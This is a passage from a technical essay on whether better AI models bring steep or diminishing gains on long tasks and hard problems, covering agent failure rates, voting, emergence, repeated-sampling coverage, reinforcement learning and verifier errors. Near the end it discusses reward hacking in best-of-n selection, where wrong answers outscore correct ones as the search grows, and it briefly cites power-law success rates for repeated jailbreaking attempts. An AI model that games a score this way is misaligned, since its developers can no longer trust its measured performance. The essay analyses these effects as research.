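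METR's tests of AI agents show something similar. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task's length increased by a fixed amount. An analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded Ord that the failure rate instead falls as a task continues, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Under Hamilton's curve, the chance of completing a task t times as long as the agent's 50% time horizon is 0.5 raised to the power tᵏ. A constant failure rate would make k equal to 1, but the estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and the estimate for humans is 0.37.

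The difference matters a lot for rare successes. The table shows what happens on a task ten times as long as an agent's horizon when a better model doubles that horizon. The last row uses the type of curve that METR fits, with the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, as METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | Success before | Success after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.1% | 3.1% | 32 |
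| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 6.3% | 16% | 2.6 |
| METR's curve (log-logistic) | 9.1% | 17% | 1.8 |

On a task 100 times as long as the horizon, the gain rises to about 42-fold under Hamilton's curve but stays just below twofold under METR's. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. The curves differ most for very short and very long tasks, where the data don't yet show which is right, so the best-known measurements of long tasks neither confirm nor rule out a large gain on the longest ones.

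The average may also differ from what happens on a single task. Ord pointed out in his original paper that across a mixture of easy and hard tasks, the overall failure rate falls even if the rate on each task is constant. In that case the 32-fold gain could still apply to a particular long proof.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Some evidence suggests that models do worse on long tasks than the formula predicts. When Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's record of earlier turns, the model made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) rates the evidence for two claims as moderate: that errors make later errors more likely, and that length alone does not explain reliability.

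If one mistake ruins the task, this effect can't reduce the success rate, because the task has already failed when the effect begins. It matters on tasks where the system could otherwise recover. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that correlation between errors makes long tasks exponentially more likely to fail. That doesn't follow if the average error rate is fixed, because correlation then concentrates the errors in fewer attempts and leaves more attempts without any. A success rate that falls faster than sᴸ suggests that the error rate rises as the task goes on.

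An agent's error rate might rise during a task for several reasons, one of which is its growing record of earlier work. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger. Under their made-up figures, the error rate rises from about 1% at the start to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. The chance of getting all 100 right is then about 1 in 49,000. If a fresh agent takes over from a short summary after every five transactions, the chance is about 16%, even after allowing for what the summaries lose.

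They also ran a real version with one language model. They measured how its accuracy fell with length and how much each handover reduced success, and predicted that splitting the work would succeed more often at 20, 50 and 100 steps. It did, and the success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. Reorganising the work can therefore bring the kind of gain that, on the steep view, would come from a better generator.

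### Catching mistakes along the way

Error correction makes the formula even less accurate. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Without error correction, even a model that made only one error in 1,000 moves would have essentially no chance of finishing.

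The team gave each move to a separate call of a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini. They sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, and threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted. The system completed every move correctly. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the right one is first to lead by v votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵛ). The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

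Voting also removes most of the advantage of a better generator. With a three-vote lead, improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per move raises the chance of completing the whole puzzle from about 34% to 88%. With a four-vote lead, both generators succeed at least 98% of the time. Without voting, the same improvement would multiply the chance of success by a number with more than 2,000 digits but still leave it practically zero.

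This worked because the model had a strategy to follow and the puzzle divides into small moves with one right answer each, and research mathematics has neither feature. The errors also have to be fairly independent. Meyerson and colleagues sampled 10,000 moves in two separate runs and found none that the model got wrong both times, but in the full run one move took 18 rounds of voting.

If errors are correlated, extra votes soon stop helping. The variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that N votes with a correlation of ρ between them are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a million votes are equivalent to only about ten independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%.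 When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Only a better model or an outside check will help with such errors.

### Searching a branching tree

The effective branching factor is the average number of options a search must follow at each step. A search with a branching factor of b examines bᵈ lines to reach depth d. At depth 20, reducing the branching factor from 10 to 8 cuts the number of lines from 10²⁰ to about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 87. At depth 6, the same change cuts the number of lines by a factor of less than four.

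This is the chain formula in another form. A generator that picks the right option one time in b gets all d levels of the line right with probability 1/bᵈ, so the saving depends on the generator improving at every level, including the hardest.

With a fixed budget, the same improvement lets the search go only about 11% deeper, from depth 20 to just over 22. This takes the system from almost certain failure to success if the solution lies at depth 22, but reaching a solution at depth 30 would still require 12 million times the budget.

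Intermediate checks change the result here as well. Suppose someone divides the 20 levels into four lemmas of five levels each, and the system can confirm each lemma separately. The search then examines 400,000 lines instead of 10²⁰, and reducing the branching factor to 8 shrinks the search only by a further factor of three. The division into lemmas helps vastly more than the better generator, but someone has to find the right lemmas.

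### Whether all-or-nothing scoring creates the jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these sudden jumps in performance come from how answers are scored. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, the score is roughly pᴸ, which can rise sharply while p improves smoothly.

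"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) reports that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. On arithmetic, sudden jumps in the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 models became smooth curves when the researchers counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. When they added more test questions, they found that small models that had seemed unable to do the sums occasionally succeeded.

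In the 1,000-step chain, a small rise in accuracy per step, from 99% to 99.5% to 99.9%, raises the share of flawless chains from 0.004% to 0.7% to 37%. Someone who sees only the share of flawless chains may think that the model has acquired a new ability.

Counting only flawless chains makes sense when a flawed one is of little use. A proof with one gap may be worth almost nothing, however many of its steps are valid. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point about a word-unscrambling test, where the number of wrong tokens was a poor guide to how many answers were exactly right. But if a mathematician can repair the gap in an afternoon, the flawed proof already had most of the value of a complete one, and the jump in flawless proofs exaggerates the progress.

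This reply defends the jump's value but not its unpredictability, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues were mainly disputing.

Later work suggests that scoring explains many jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice tests began to rise only after the model's training error fell below a certain level, even under continuous scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting point fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers on an addition task, again under a continuous score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) finds abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. These results allow for real jumps in what a model has learned, but they come from small models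 or ordinary tests, which are very different from work on open conjectures.

The latest formal treatments, from 2026, put the burden of proof on whoever claims a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether the jump still appears with a continuous score, with different prompts, and when easy and hard questions are analyzed separately. It also recommends checking whether some internal measure of progress changed beforehand.

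*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) calculates how much scale a model needs before its success rate jumps. If errors fall as a power α of the model's scale, an answer with L parts reaches a given success rate only at L^(1/α) times the scale that a single part requires. With α at 0.5, an answer with 100 parts needs 10,000 times the scale. Progress on long proofs could therefore be steep and require a lot of compute, as on the largest Hex board.

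### What each calculation favours

The last column of the table gives the view that each result would favour if its assumption held for hard proofs.

| What changes | By how much | Assumption | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of results above 4 SD, after a shift of 0.5 SD | 7.3 times | Normal tail, same spread | Steep |
| Best score, from 10,000 to 1 million draws | 1.0 SD | Normal tail, same generator | Diminishing returns |
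| Best output, for each hundredfold increase in draws | 10 times | Power-law tail of 1/x² | Between steep and diminishing returns |
| Success over 1,000 steps, when accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% | About 150 times | Equal, independent steps and no recovery | Steep |
| Success over a million steps, for the same rise in accuracy | 2.6 times | A three-vote lead at every step and independent errors | Against steep, since extra votes can replace a better generator |
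| Success on tasks ten times the horizon, when the horizon doubles | 1.8 to 32 times | Depends on the curve fitted to the data | Undecided |
| Cost of searching to depth 20, when branching falls from 10 to 8 | 87 times less | Equal improvement at every level and no intermediate checks | Steep |
| Depth reached on a fixed budget, for the same fall in branching | 11% | The same | Diminishing returns |
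| Share of flawless answers, while accuracy per step rises smoothly | Arbitrarily steep for long answers | All-or-nothing scoring | Discounting if a flawed answer has value, steep if it has none |

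## What repeated attempts by language models show

We need experiments to learn which of these assumptions hold for real systems. The most direct one is to keep the model fixed, let it attempt the same problems thousands of times, and measure the share it solves at least once. If that share keeps rising with more attempts, extra search reaches harder problems. If it levels off, the model either can't solve the remaining problems or solves them so rarely that the search required is impractical.

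### Ten thousand attempts at one problem

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). It used five collections of problems: grade-school word problems, harder word problems from the MATH collection, mathematics problems stated in Lean, competitive programming problems, and bugs from real software projects. For most collections, the researchers drew 10,000 attempts at each problem. Every attempt started from the same prompt, and none could learn from the others. They drew only 250 attempts at each software bug because each one is a long exchange with an editing tool.

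| Model and problems | Coverage with few attempts | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% (1 attempt) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% (1 attempt) | 57% (10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 82.9% (100 attempts) | 98.4% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software bugs | 15.9% (1 attempt) | 56% (250) |
| Pythia models of eight sizes, competitive programming | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

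With 250 attempts per bug, a much weaker model fixed more of the software bugs than the best system of the time, which fixed 43% with one attempt each. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6%, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 in total and fixed 26.7%. All these models are long out of date, and people had already solved every problem in the collections, so the shape of the curves is more useful today than the scores.

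A model that makes 10,000 attempts at a word problem may sometimes hit the right number by luck. To check, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the chains of reasoning behind Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers to grade-school problems and found that over 90% were sound. On the hardest of these problems, which the model got right at most a tenth of the time, 11 of the 15 chains were sound and one was not. The other three were for a problem with a wrong answer in the answer key. This suggests that luck explains few of the correct answers a fairly good model gives on easy problems. It may explain more of the 57% for a very weak model such as Pythia-160M.

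On most tasks, the logarithm of coverage shrank towards zero roughly as a power of the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues warn that this rule is less exact than those relating a model's performance to its training compute. It fitted worst on the Lean problems, which are the closest of the five tasks to theorem proving. Coverage is also useful only if someone can recognise the correct attempt, which is a separate difficulty.

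### Why the average improves so slowly

The power law is puzzling because the chance of failing a single problem should fall much faster with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k.

Using the 2024 data, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the failure rate falls exponentially with repeated attempts on each of the 128 MATH problems, while the average over all 128 follows a power law. The average behaves differently because the problems vary enormously in difficulty.

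After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved any problem with a success rate well above 1 in k, and has almost certainly not solved one with a rate well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with success rates below 1/k. Suppose that near zero the density of problems with success rate p is C·p^(b−1), where C and b are constants. The share of problems with rates below 1/k is then proportional to k^(−b), which is a power law. The exact calculation averages the failure rate over all problems:

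∫ (1 − p)ᵏ · C · p^(b−1) dp ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b) for large k,

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a fixed number once b is known. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. Under mild conditions, coverage can follow a power law with exponent b only if the success rates have this distribution near zero.

If the exponent is 0.3, then among 1,000 problems that a model solves less than 1% of the time, about 500 have success rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, about 250 between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, about 125 in the next tenfold range, and so on. With each tenfold increase in attempts, the model solves about half of the remaining problems. If 40% of a collection is unsolved after 1,000 attempts per problem, 20% will be unsolved after 10,000, 10% after 100,000 and 5% after a million. More precisely, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/0.3), or about 10.1, times as many attempts.

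The measured exponents are close to the one in this example. The table uses the curves that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to three Pythia models on MATH. Its last column gives the increase in attempts needed to halve the unsolved share once a model has solved most of the problems.

| Model | Exponent | Fitted coverage, 1 attempt | Fitted coverage, 10,000 attempts | Attempts needed to halve the unsolved share |
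|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.194 | 0.03% | 26% | 36 times as many |
| Pythia-1B | 0.315 | 0.4% | 74% | 9 times as many |
| Pythia-12B | 0.370 | 1.6% | 87% | 6.5 times as many |

These are strongly diminishing returns, and they come from the collection of problems as much as from the model. Results from jailbreaking, in which people try to make a model comply with a harmful request, show this. For most models, the failure rate over repeated jailbreaking attempts also followed a power law. For Llama 3 8B it fell faster than any power law, because all 159 requests had a high enough success rate to work within the allowed number of attempts, leaving no long tail of very hard cases to slow the average decline.

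Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmarks produce power laws partly because their designers deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to neat patterns. Nobody designed the set of open conjectures to have such a spread, and the ones people could solve are no longer open, so an exponent measured on school mathematics may not apply to them.

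The same work describes a way to forecast coverage from fewer attempts. It estimates the distribution of success rates and calculates coverage from that, rather than extending the curve. On artificial data with a known answer, this cut the relative error in the exponent about tenfold. But for problems the model has never solved, the estimate uses only how many there are, and their success rates come from the assumed shape of the distribution. A forecast of how a system will do on its hardest problems therefore depends mostly on that assumption.

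### What a better generator adds

When success is rare, raising the success rate helps about as much as raising the number of attempts by the same factor. With a success rate of p and k attempts, doubling the rate makes the chance of failing every time (1 − 2p)ᵏ, and doubling the attempts makes it (1 − p)²ᵏ. Both are close to exp(−2pk). For example, a model that solves a problem in one of every 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Doubling either the success rate or the number of attempts raises that chance to 86%.

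Doubling every small success rate therefore raises coverage as much as doubling the search budget. With an exponent of 0.3, either change leaves 81% of the previously unsolved problems unsolved. Even the sevenfold gain from a shift of half a standard deviation at 4 SD would leave 55% of them unsolved. So a large gain on each hard problem can still look modest across a collection.

The result is different if the system solves almost nothing. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 problems, each with a success rate of 1 in 100,000, and makes 100 attempts at each. It can expect one solution. Doubling the success rate doubles the expected number of solutions to two, because each problem is still very unlikely to be solved. Work on open conjectures is closer to this case, so a better model can multiply the number of conjectures settled while barely reducing the number that remain open. The gain will be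 smaller if the solutions come from a few easier problems that the old model would have solved anyway.

It is less clear whether real models improve by the same factor on every problem. Brown and colleagues found that the coverage curves of models from one family have nearly the same shape and differ mainly by a shift along the axis of attempts. If so, a stronger model reduces the number of attempts needed by about the same factor at every level of coverage, and its advantage doesn't grow on the hardest problems.

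The exponents rise steadily with model size, which suggests that the advantage does grow somewhat. With one attempt, fitted coverage barely differs between Pythia-6.9B (1.4%) and Pythia-12B (1.6%). But the smaller model needs 10,000 attempts to reach 84%, while the larger one needs only about 5,300. Each attempt by the larger model takes about 1.7 times as much computing, though, so the two models need nearly the same total computing to reach that coverage.

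The effect is larger across the whole Pythia family. Pythia-70M needs about 31 attempts to match one by Pythia-12B, but 10,000 attempts to match about 21, a ratio of nearly 500. The larger model has about 170 times as many parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), which is a rough guide to how much more compute it uses per attempt. By that measure, the small model needs less compute to reach low coverage, while the large one needs less to reach high coverage. However, the fitted curves are crude at the low end. The curve for Pythia-160M gives a single-attempt coverage of 0.14%, half the measured value, so I trust the direction of this result more than its size.

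Results for Llama models were similarly mixed. For the same amount of computing, the 8-billion-parameter model always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on both sets of word problems and on the Lean problems. On competitive programming, where weak models had the most trouble, the larger model was almost always the better use of the computing.

### Where more attempts stopped helping

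Given unlimited attempts, a language model that gives every string of text some probability, however small, would eventually write every proof. In practice, we can't tell a tiny success rate from zero. If a model fails 10,000 times in a row, we can be fairly confident that its success rate is below about 1 in 3,300, but it could be 1 in 100,000 or zero. The Pythia models failed completely at competitive programming, and their success rate could also be either tiny or zero. Brown and colleagues guess that those models had seen too little code in training.

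Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, studied ceilings using problems of adjustable difficulty, which a program generated from 40 templates. In one, the model must count the ways to distribute a set of letters among containers, and adding letters makes the problem harder. The researchers tested reasoning models from the first half of 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

On the easier letter problems, raising the number of attempts from 1 to 32 brought the models' success rate close to 100%. The benefit shrank as the problems got harder, and at the sixth and highest level none of the attempts succeeded. Yet a standard method can solve one problem at that level with only 36 intermediate results, which would easily have fitted into the models' working memory. Sun and colleagues speculate that further attempts would not have helped.

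That conclusion goes beyond the data, because the experiment used at most 64 attempts per problem. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem fails 64 times in a row more than half the time. The power laws above describe problems with success rates of 1 in 1,000 and lower, and 64 attempts are too few to distinguish those from impossible ones. The experiment does show that a modest increase in difficulty can lower a model's success rate from near certainty to a level too low to detect in dozens of attempts.

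Sun and colleagues' analysis of the models' reasoning gives a better argument for a real ceiling. They examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to problems about the rank of a matrix, which can be solved by a routine calculation. As the matrices grew, the share of the reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% to under 40%, replaced by guesses about the final answer. When the model did calculate, its arithmetic was more reliable on the harder problems. The model was increasingly skipping a tedious method that would have worked. If it tends to do so on every attempt, the attempts fail for the same reason, and repeating them helps much less than it would if the failures were unrelated.

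Success rates can also level off at far larger budgets. *MOOSE-Star* (Yang and Bing, 2026) tested whether language models could arrive at a scientific paper's central hypothesis from only the research question and a survey of earlier work. The papers came mostly from biology, chemistry and medicine. Yang and Bing classified each hypothesis by how many outside ideas it needed, from one to three. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, would count as needing one idea, the chain rule from calculus.

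In nearly 60,000 attempts by one model, the success rate was 9.5% for hypotheses that needed one idea, 1.2% for two and 0.23% for three. If each idea were an independent step with a 9.5% chance of success, the rates for two and three would be 0.9% and 0.08%. The success rate therefore falls a little more slowly than the chain formula predicts, though the rate for three ideas is based on only 20 successes.

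In another test, Yang and Bing had a smaller model make about 9,500 attempts for each of 109 papers. A judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, compared each attempt with a hypothesis that their own system had written after being given the right outside ideas. The share of papers with at least one attempt that won or tied levelled off at about 38.5%. The share was 53% for papers that needed one outside idea, 37% for those that needed two, and 8% for those that needed three.

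An average success rate can hide large differences between papers. If every three-idea paper had a success rate of 0.23%, 9,500 attempts would yield about 22 successes on each, and coverage would be nearly 100%. Coverage of 8% means that repeated attempts succeeded on at most three or four of these papers. The weaker model and the different test may explain part of the gap, but such a gap would also appear if the successes came from a few papers and most of the others had success rates near zero.

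The ceiling is unlikely to result from harsh judging alone. An unreliable judge could award a tie by mistake in any of the 9,500 comparisons per paper, which raises coverage. But attempts were compared with a hypothesis from a system that already had the key ideas, so an attempt could be reasonable science and still lose. Also, no tool checks hypotheses the way Lean checks proofs, so the result may not carry over to proofs.

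### Dividing the work

Yang and Bing's main proposal is to split the task into steps. In each step, the system picks one outside idea from a list of candidates and works it into the hypothesis. The success rates of these steps hardly depended on how many ideas the whole hypothesis needed. For three-idea hypotheses, the model picked the right idea from 15 candidates 24% of the time, and a quarter of its attempts to work in the right idea succeeded.

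Splitting the task helps only if each step is checked and retried separately. Without checks, all six choices would have to succeed in a row, and the chance of that is about 0.02%, a tenth of the rate for writing the whole hypothesis at once. With checks, a right pick takes about 4.1 tries on average and a successful write-up about 3.9, so three ideas take about 24 tries, compared with about 430 for the undivided task. For a one-idea hypothesis the saving is small, from about 11 tries to 9.

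But someone has to know when a step has succeeded. Yang and Bing knew which ideas each paper had used because the papers cited them. They counted a paper as finished when their system reached those ideas, which it did for all 109 papers within about 6,000 calls to the model. A researcher with an open problem has no list of the ideas the solution will use, and Lean can't supply one.

In longer runs, a system without a way to check its answers may also abandon a correct one. On Sun and colleagues' easiest problems, about 38% of the responses that ended with a wrong answer had reached the correct one earlier. More reasoning within one attempt is therefore not always more search, even if each added step looks like progress.

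### What harder problems cost

In September 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that current AI systems search less efficiently than mathematicians, so their search time should grow faster than a human's as proofs get longer. An AI might therefore be much faster than a mathematician at finding short proofs but slower at finding long ones.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested a version of this idea. Project Euler is a website with problems that take both mathematical insight and programming, and it records how quickly people solve each new one. Holmes and Schmitt measured a problem's difficulty by the average time of the five fastest people. They took 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 recent problems and calculated how many tokens each system used per correct answer, counting the tokens it spent on failures. They then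 fitted the relation

machine cost = a · (human time)ᵇ.

If Gowers is right, the exponent b should be greater than 1. It was below 1 for 20 of the 25 systems, including GPT-5.4 (0.64), Claude Opus 4.6 (0.72) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.47). At an exponent of 0.64, the model uses only 4.4 times as many tokens on a problem that takes people ten times as long.

This looks like strong evidence against the diminishing-returns view, but it covers only problems that a system solved in at least half its attempts. Holmes and Schmitt had to exclude problems with no successes, since their cost per success would be infinite. Lowering the cutoff to 25% raised the exponent for GPT-5.4 to 0.75, and raising the cutoff to 75% reduced the exponent to 0.51. The exponent stayed below 1 in both cases, but it was higher when harder problems were included.

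Holmes and Schmitt suggest other reasons for the low exponents. People may spend much of their time writing and debugging code, which models do very quickly. Models may also waste tokens by repeatedly checking their answers to easy problems, which would make the increase in tokens needed for harder problems look smaller than it is.

The success rates, by contrast, fell roughly exponentially with human time for most systems, as they would under a constant failure rate. GPT-5.4's success rate halved with about every four additional hours of human time. The table extends that trend to longer problems and shows how success rates would change if a better model doubled the half-life from 4.07 hours.

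| Time the fastest people need | Success rate now | Expected attempts per success | Success rate with twice the half-life | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 1.2 | 92% | 1.1 times |
| 4 hours | 51% | 2.0 | 71% | 1.4 times |
| 12 hours | 13% | 7.7 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 40 hours | 0.11% | about 900 | 3.3% | 30 times |

The number of attempts per success would rise about 770-fold from a one-hour problem to a 40-hour one, while the fitted relation predicts only an 11-fold rise in total tokens. These can't both be right for long problems. If the success rate keeps falling exponentially, the tokens needed per success must eventually grow much faster than the time a human needs, and reliability becomes the main limit on what the system can do.

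The last column matches the steep view's prediction of a gain too small to notice on short problems and very large on long ones. But the lower half of the table is extrapolated. GPT-5.4's success rate falls to 50% on problems that take people roughly four hours, and only three or four of the 50 problems took longer than that. The fit used six averages per system and left out any group of problems on which the system never succeeded. A failure rate that falls as a task goes on fits METR's data on other tasks better, and would make the gain on long problems much smaller.

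Models solved harder problems when they were given extra structure. GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on problems that took people 0.56 hours, and a version that could break problems into parts, use tools and retry reached 1.44 hours. For xAI's Grok 4 Fast, the figure rose from 0.32 to 1.73 hours. These weren't controlled comparisons, because the numbers of problems and attempts also differed. All five systems with cost exponents above 1 had this kind of structure, although most of those estimates were very uncertain. Organised search may therefore solve harder problems at a cost that grows as Gowers expected.

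As models improved between March 2025 and March 2026, the length of problem that the best model without such structure solved half the time grew from about five minutes to over four hours. Holmes and Schmitt estimate that this length doubled roughly every 75 days, based on only seven models. In these data, giving a fixed model a larger budget produced no comparable gain.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

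Much of the recent improvement in language models' mathematical ability came from reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about what it changes. Some think it only makes a model more likely to produce correct answers that it already produced occasionally. If so, raising a success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 would be equivalent to a search budget 100 times larger, with the extra computation done in advance during training. Others think training can teach a model methods or combinations of skills that the original would not have found in any practical number of attempts.

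Comparing the two models' coverage over many attempts can test this. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. After training, it solves one of them half the time and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 has risen from 1% to 25%. With 1,000 attempts per problem, however, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained one solves only one. Training would have made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

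The test can mislead in both directions. If the original model fails 1,000 times on a problem that the trained model solves, the ability may still not be new, because the original model's success rate may be 1 in 10,000. On problems with short numerical answers, the original model can catch up through lucky guesses. Problems that require a formal proof avoid lucky guesses, but the original model's success rate may still be too low to detect.

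Sun and colleagues instead controlled what the model learned. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it on problems that differed from the training problems in a known way.

Training often helped a great deal on harder versions of familiar problems. Accuracy on a type of logic puzzle started at 30% and rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points at a harder level. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. The gains disappeared on even harder problems. When the model trained on the first four levels of problems about greatest common factors, its accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3%.

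The model did worse when it had to combine skills. For example, it might learn to find the greatest common factor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of a polynomial, and then be asked about the greatest common factor of two polynomials. It usually became good at each skill but still failed on the combined problems. On problems that looked familiar but needed a different method, its accuracy mostly stayed near zero. On one set of matrix problems, the original model had done unusually well with the new method, but training made it worse.

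These results favour the deflationary account for small models with little training. They don't settle the question, because Sun and colleagues measured accuracy, not coverage over many attempts, so we can't tell what the original model would have solved with a large search budget. A laboratory that trains a much larger model on a far wider range of problems may also get it to combine skills that this experiment kept separate.

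Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model produces one during training. If the success rate on a problem is one in a million, 1,000 training attempts have about a 0.1% chance of including a success, and without one the model gets no signal from that problem. Developers can try to get around this by training on easier problems first, which may raise the success rate on the hard ones until some attempts succeed. Whether that works depends on how far skills carry over from easier problems to harder ones, and in Sun and colleagues' experiments they did not carry far.

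## Whether a system can pick out its rare successes

A system that has produced a correct answer must still pick it out. The usual method is best-of-n selection, in which the system produces n candidates, a verifier scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. With a perfect verifier, best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one candidate is correct. Real verifiers make mistakes, and a larger search gives them more chances to make them.

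*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how much those mistakes reduce accuracy. A small model answered 512 grade-school mathematics questions 32 times each, and a verifier chose one answer per question. A perfect verifier chose a correct answer for 77% of the questions, which equals the coverage. Flipping 10% of its verdicts lowered that to 53%, flipping 30% lowered it to 29%, and flipping half lowered it to 21%, no better than picking at random. A verifier that checked only the format of the answer also got 21%.

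A verifier that was right 90% of the time therefore kept more than half of the possible gain. But these questions were easy, since about one answer in five was correct. Suppose that a share p of the candidates is correct, and that the verifier passes all of those and a share f of the wrong ones. A candidate that passes is then correct with probability p/(p + f(1 − p)):

| Share of candidates that are correct | Verifier passes 1 wrong answer in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
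|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 50% |

A larger search makes it more likely that at least one candidate is correct, but it doesn't make a passing answer more trustworthy, because the number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. For passing answers to be right half the time, the verifier must pass wrong answers about as rarely as the generator produces correct ones.

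### The best correct answer against the best wrong one

Most learned verifiers give a score rather than a verdict. Taking the highest of n scores is like setting a pass mark that rises with n, so when n is large the result depends on which answers score very high. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this by comparing the top scores of correct and wrong answers. If each candidate is correct with probability p, about np of the n candidates are correct and n(1 − p) are wrong. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scored correct answer scores above the highest-scored wrong one.

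Suppose both sets of scores follow normal distributions. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln n) SDs above its mean. If we ignore for now how many answers are of each kind, the best correct answer leads the best wrong one by about

(difference of means) − (SD of wrong scores − SD of correct scores) × √(2 ln n).

The first term is fixed, while the second grows without limit unless the SDs are equal. With few candidates, the averages mostly decide the contest. With enough candidates, the group whose scores vary more wins, even if its average is lower. This produces four patterns:

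| Higher average score | More varied scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards zero |

The third pattern is the most deceptive, because a developer who tests the system with a few dozen candidates will see it improve. Yano and colleagues identify it with reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores without doing what the score is meant to measure. Setting the lead to zero gives the number of candidates at which the best wrong answer catches up:

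n* = exp((difference of means)² / (2 × (difference of SDs)²)).

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the SDs differ by 0.25, the useful size of the search, n*, is e⁸, or about 3,000. Doubling the difference in SDs to 0.5 cuts n* about 400-fold, to e², or about 7.

The formula gives a rough scale, not the best number of candidates to stop at. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25 and half the answers are correct, an exact calculation gives an accuracy of about 74% with 25 candidates and 63% with 3,000.

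It also ignores how rare correct answers are, which matters a great deal for hard problems. Yano and colleagues give a version that replaces n with the expected numbers of correct and wrong answers. If only 1% of the answers in this example are correct, this version has no crossover, because the best wrong answer is ahead from the start.

We can see why by comparing how common each score is among correct and wrong answers. In the example, no score is more than about three times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones, so choosing by score can't raise the odds of being right more than about threefold, however many candidates there are. A 1% chance becomes about 3% at best, and one in a million becomes about three in a million. A search over a million candidates applies 20 bits of optimisation to the score, but it raises the odds of being right by at most about 1.6 bits.

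### What happens with real reward models

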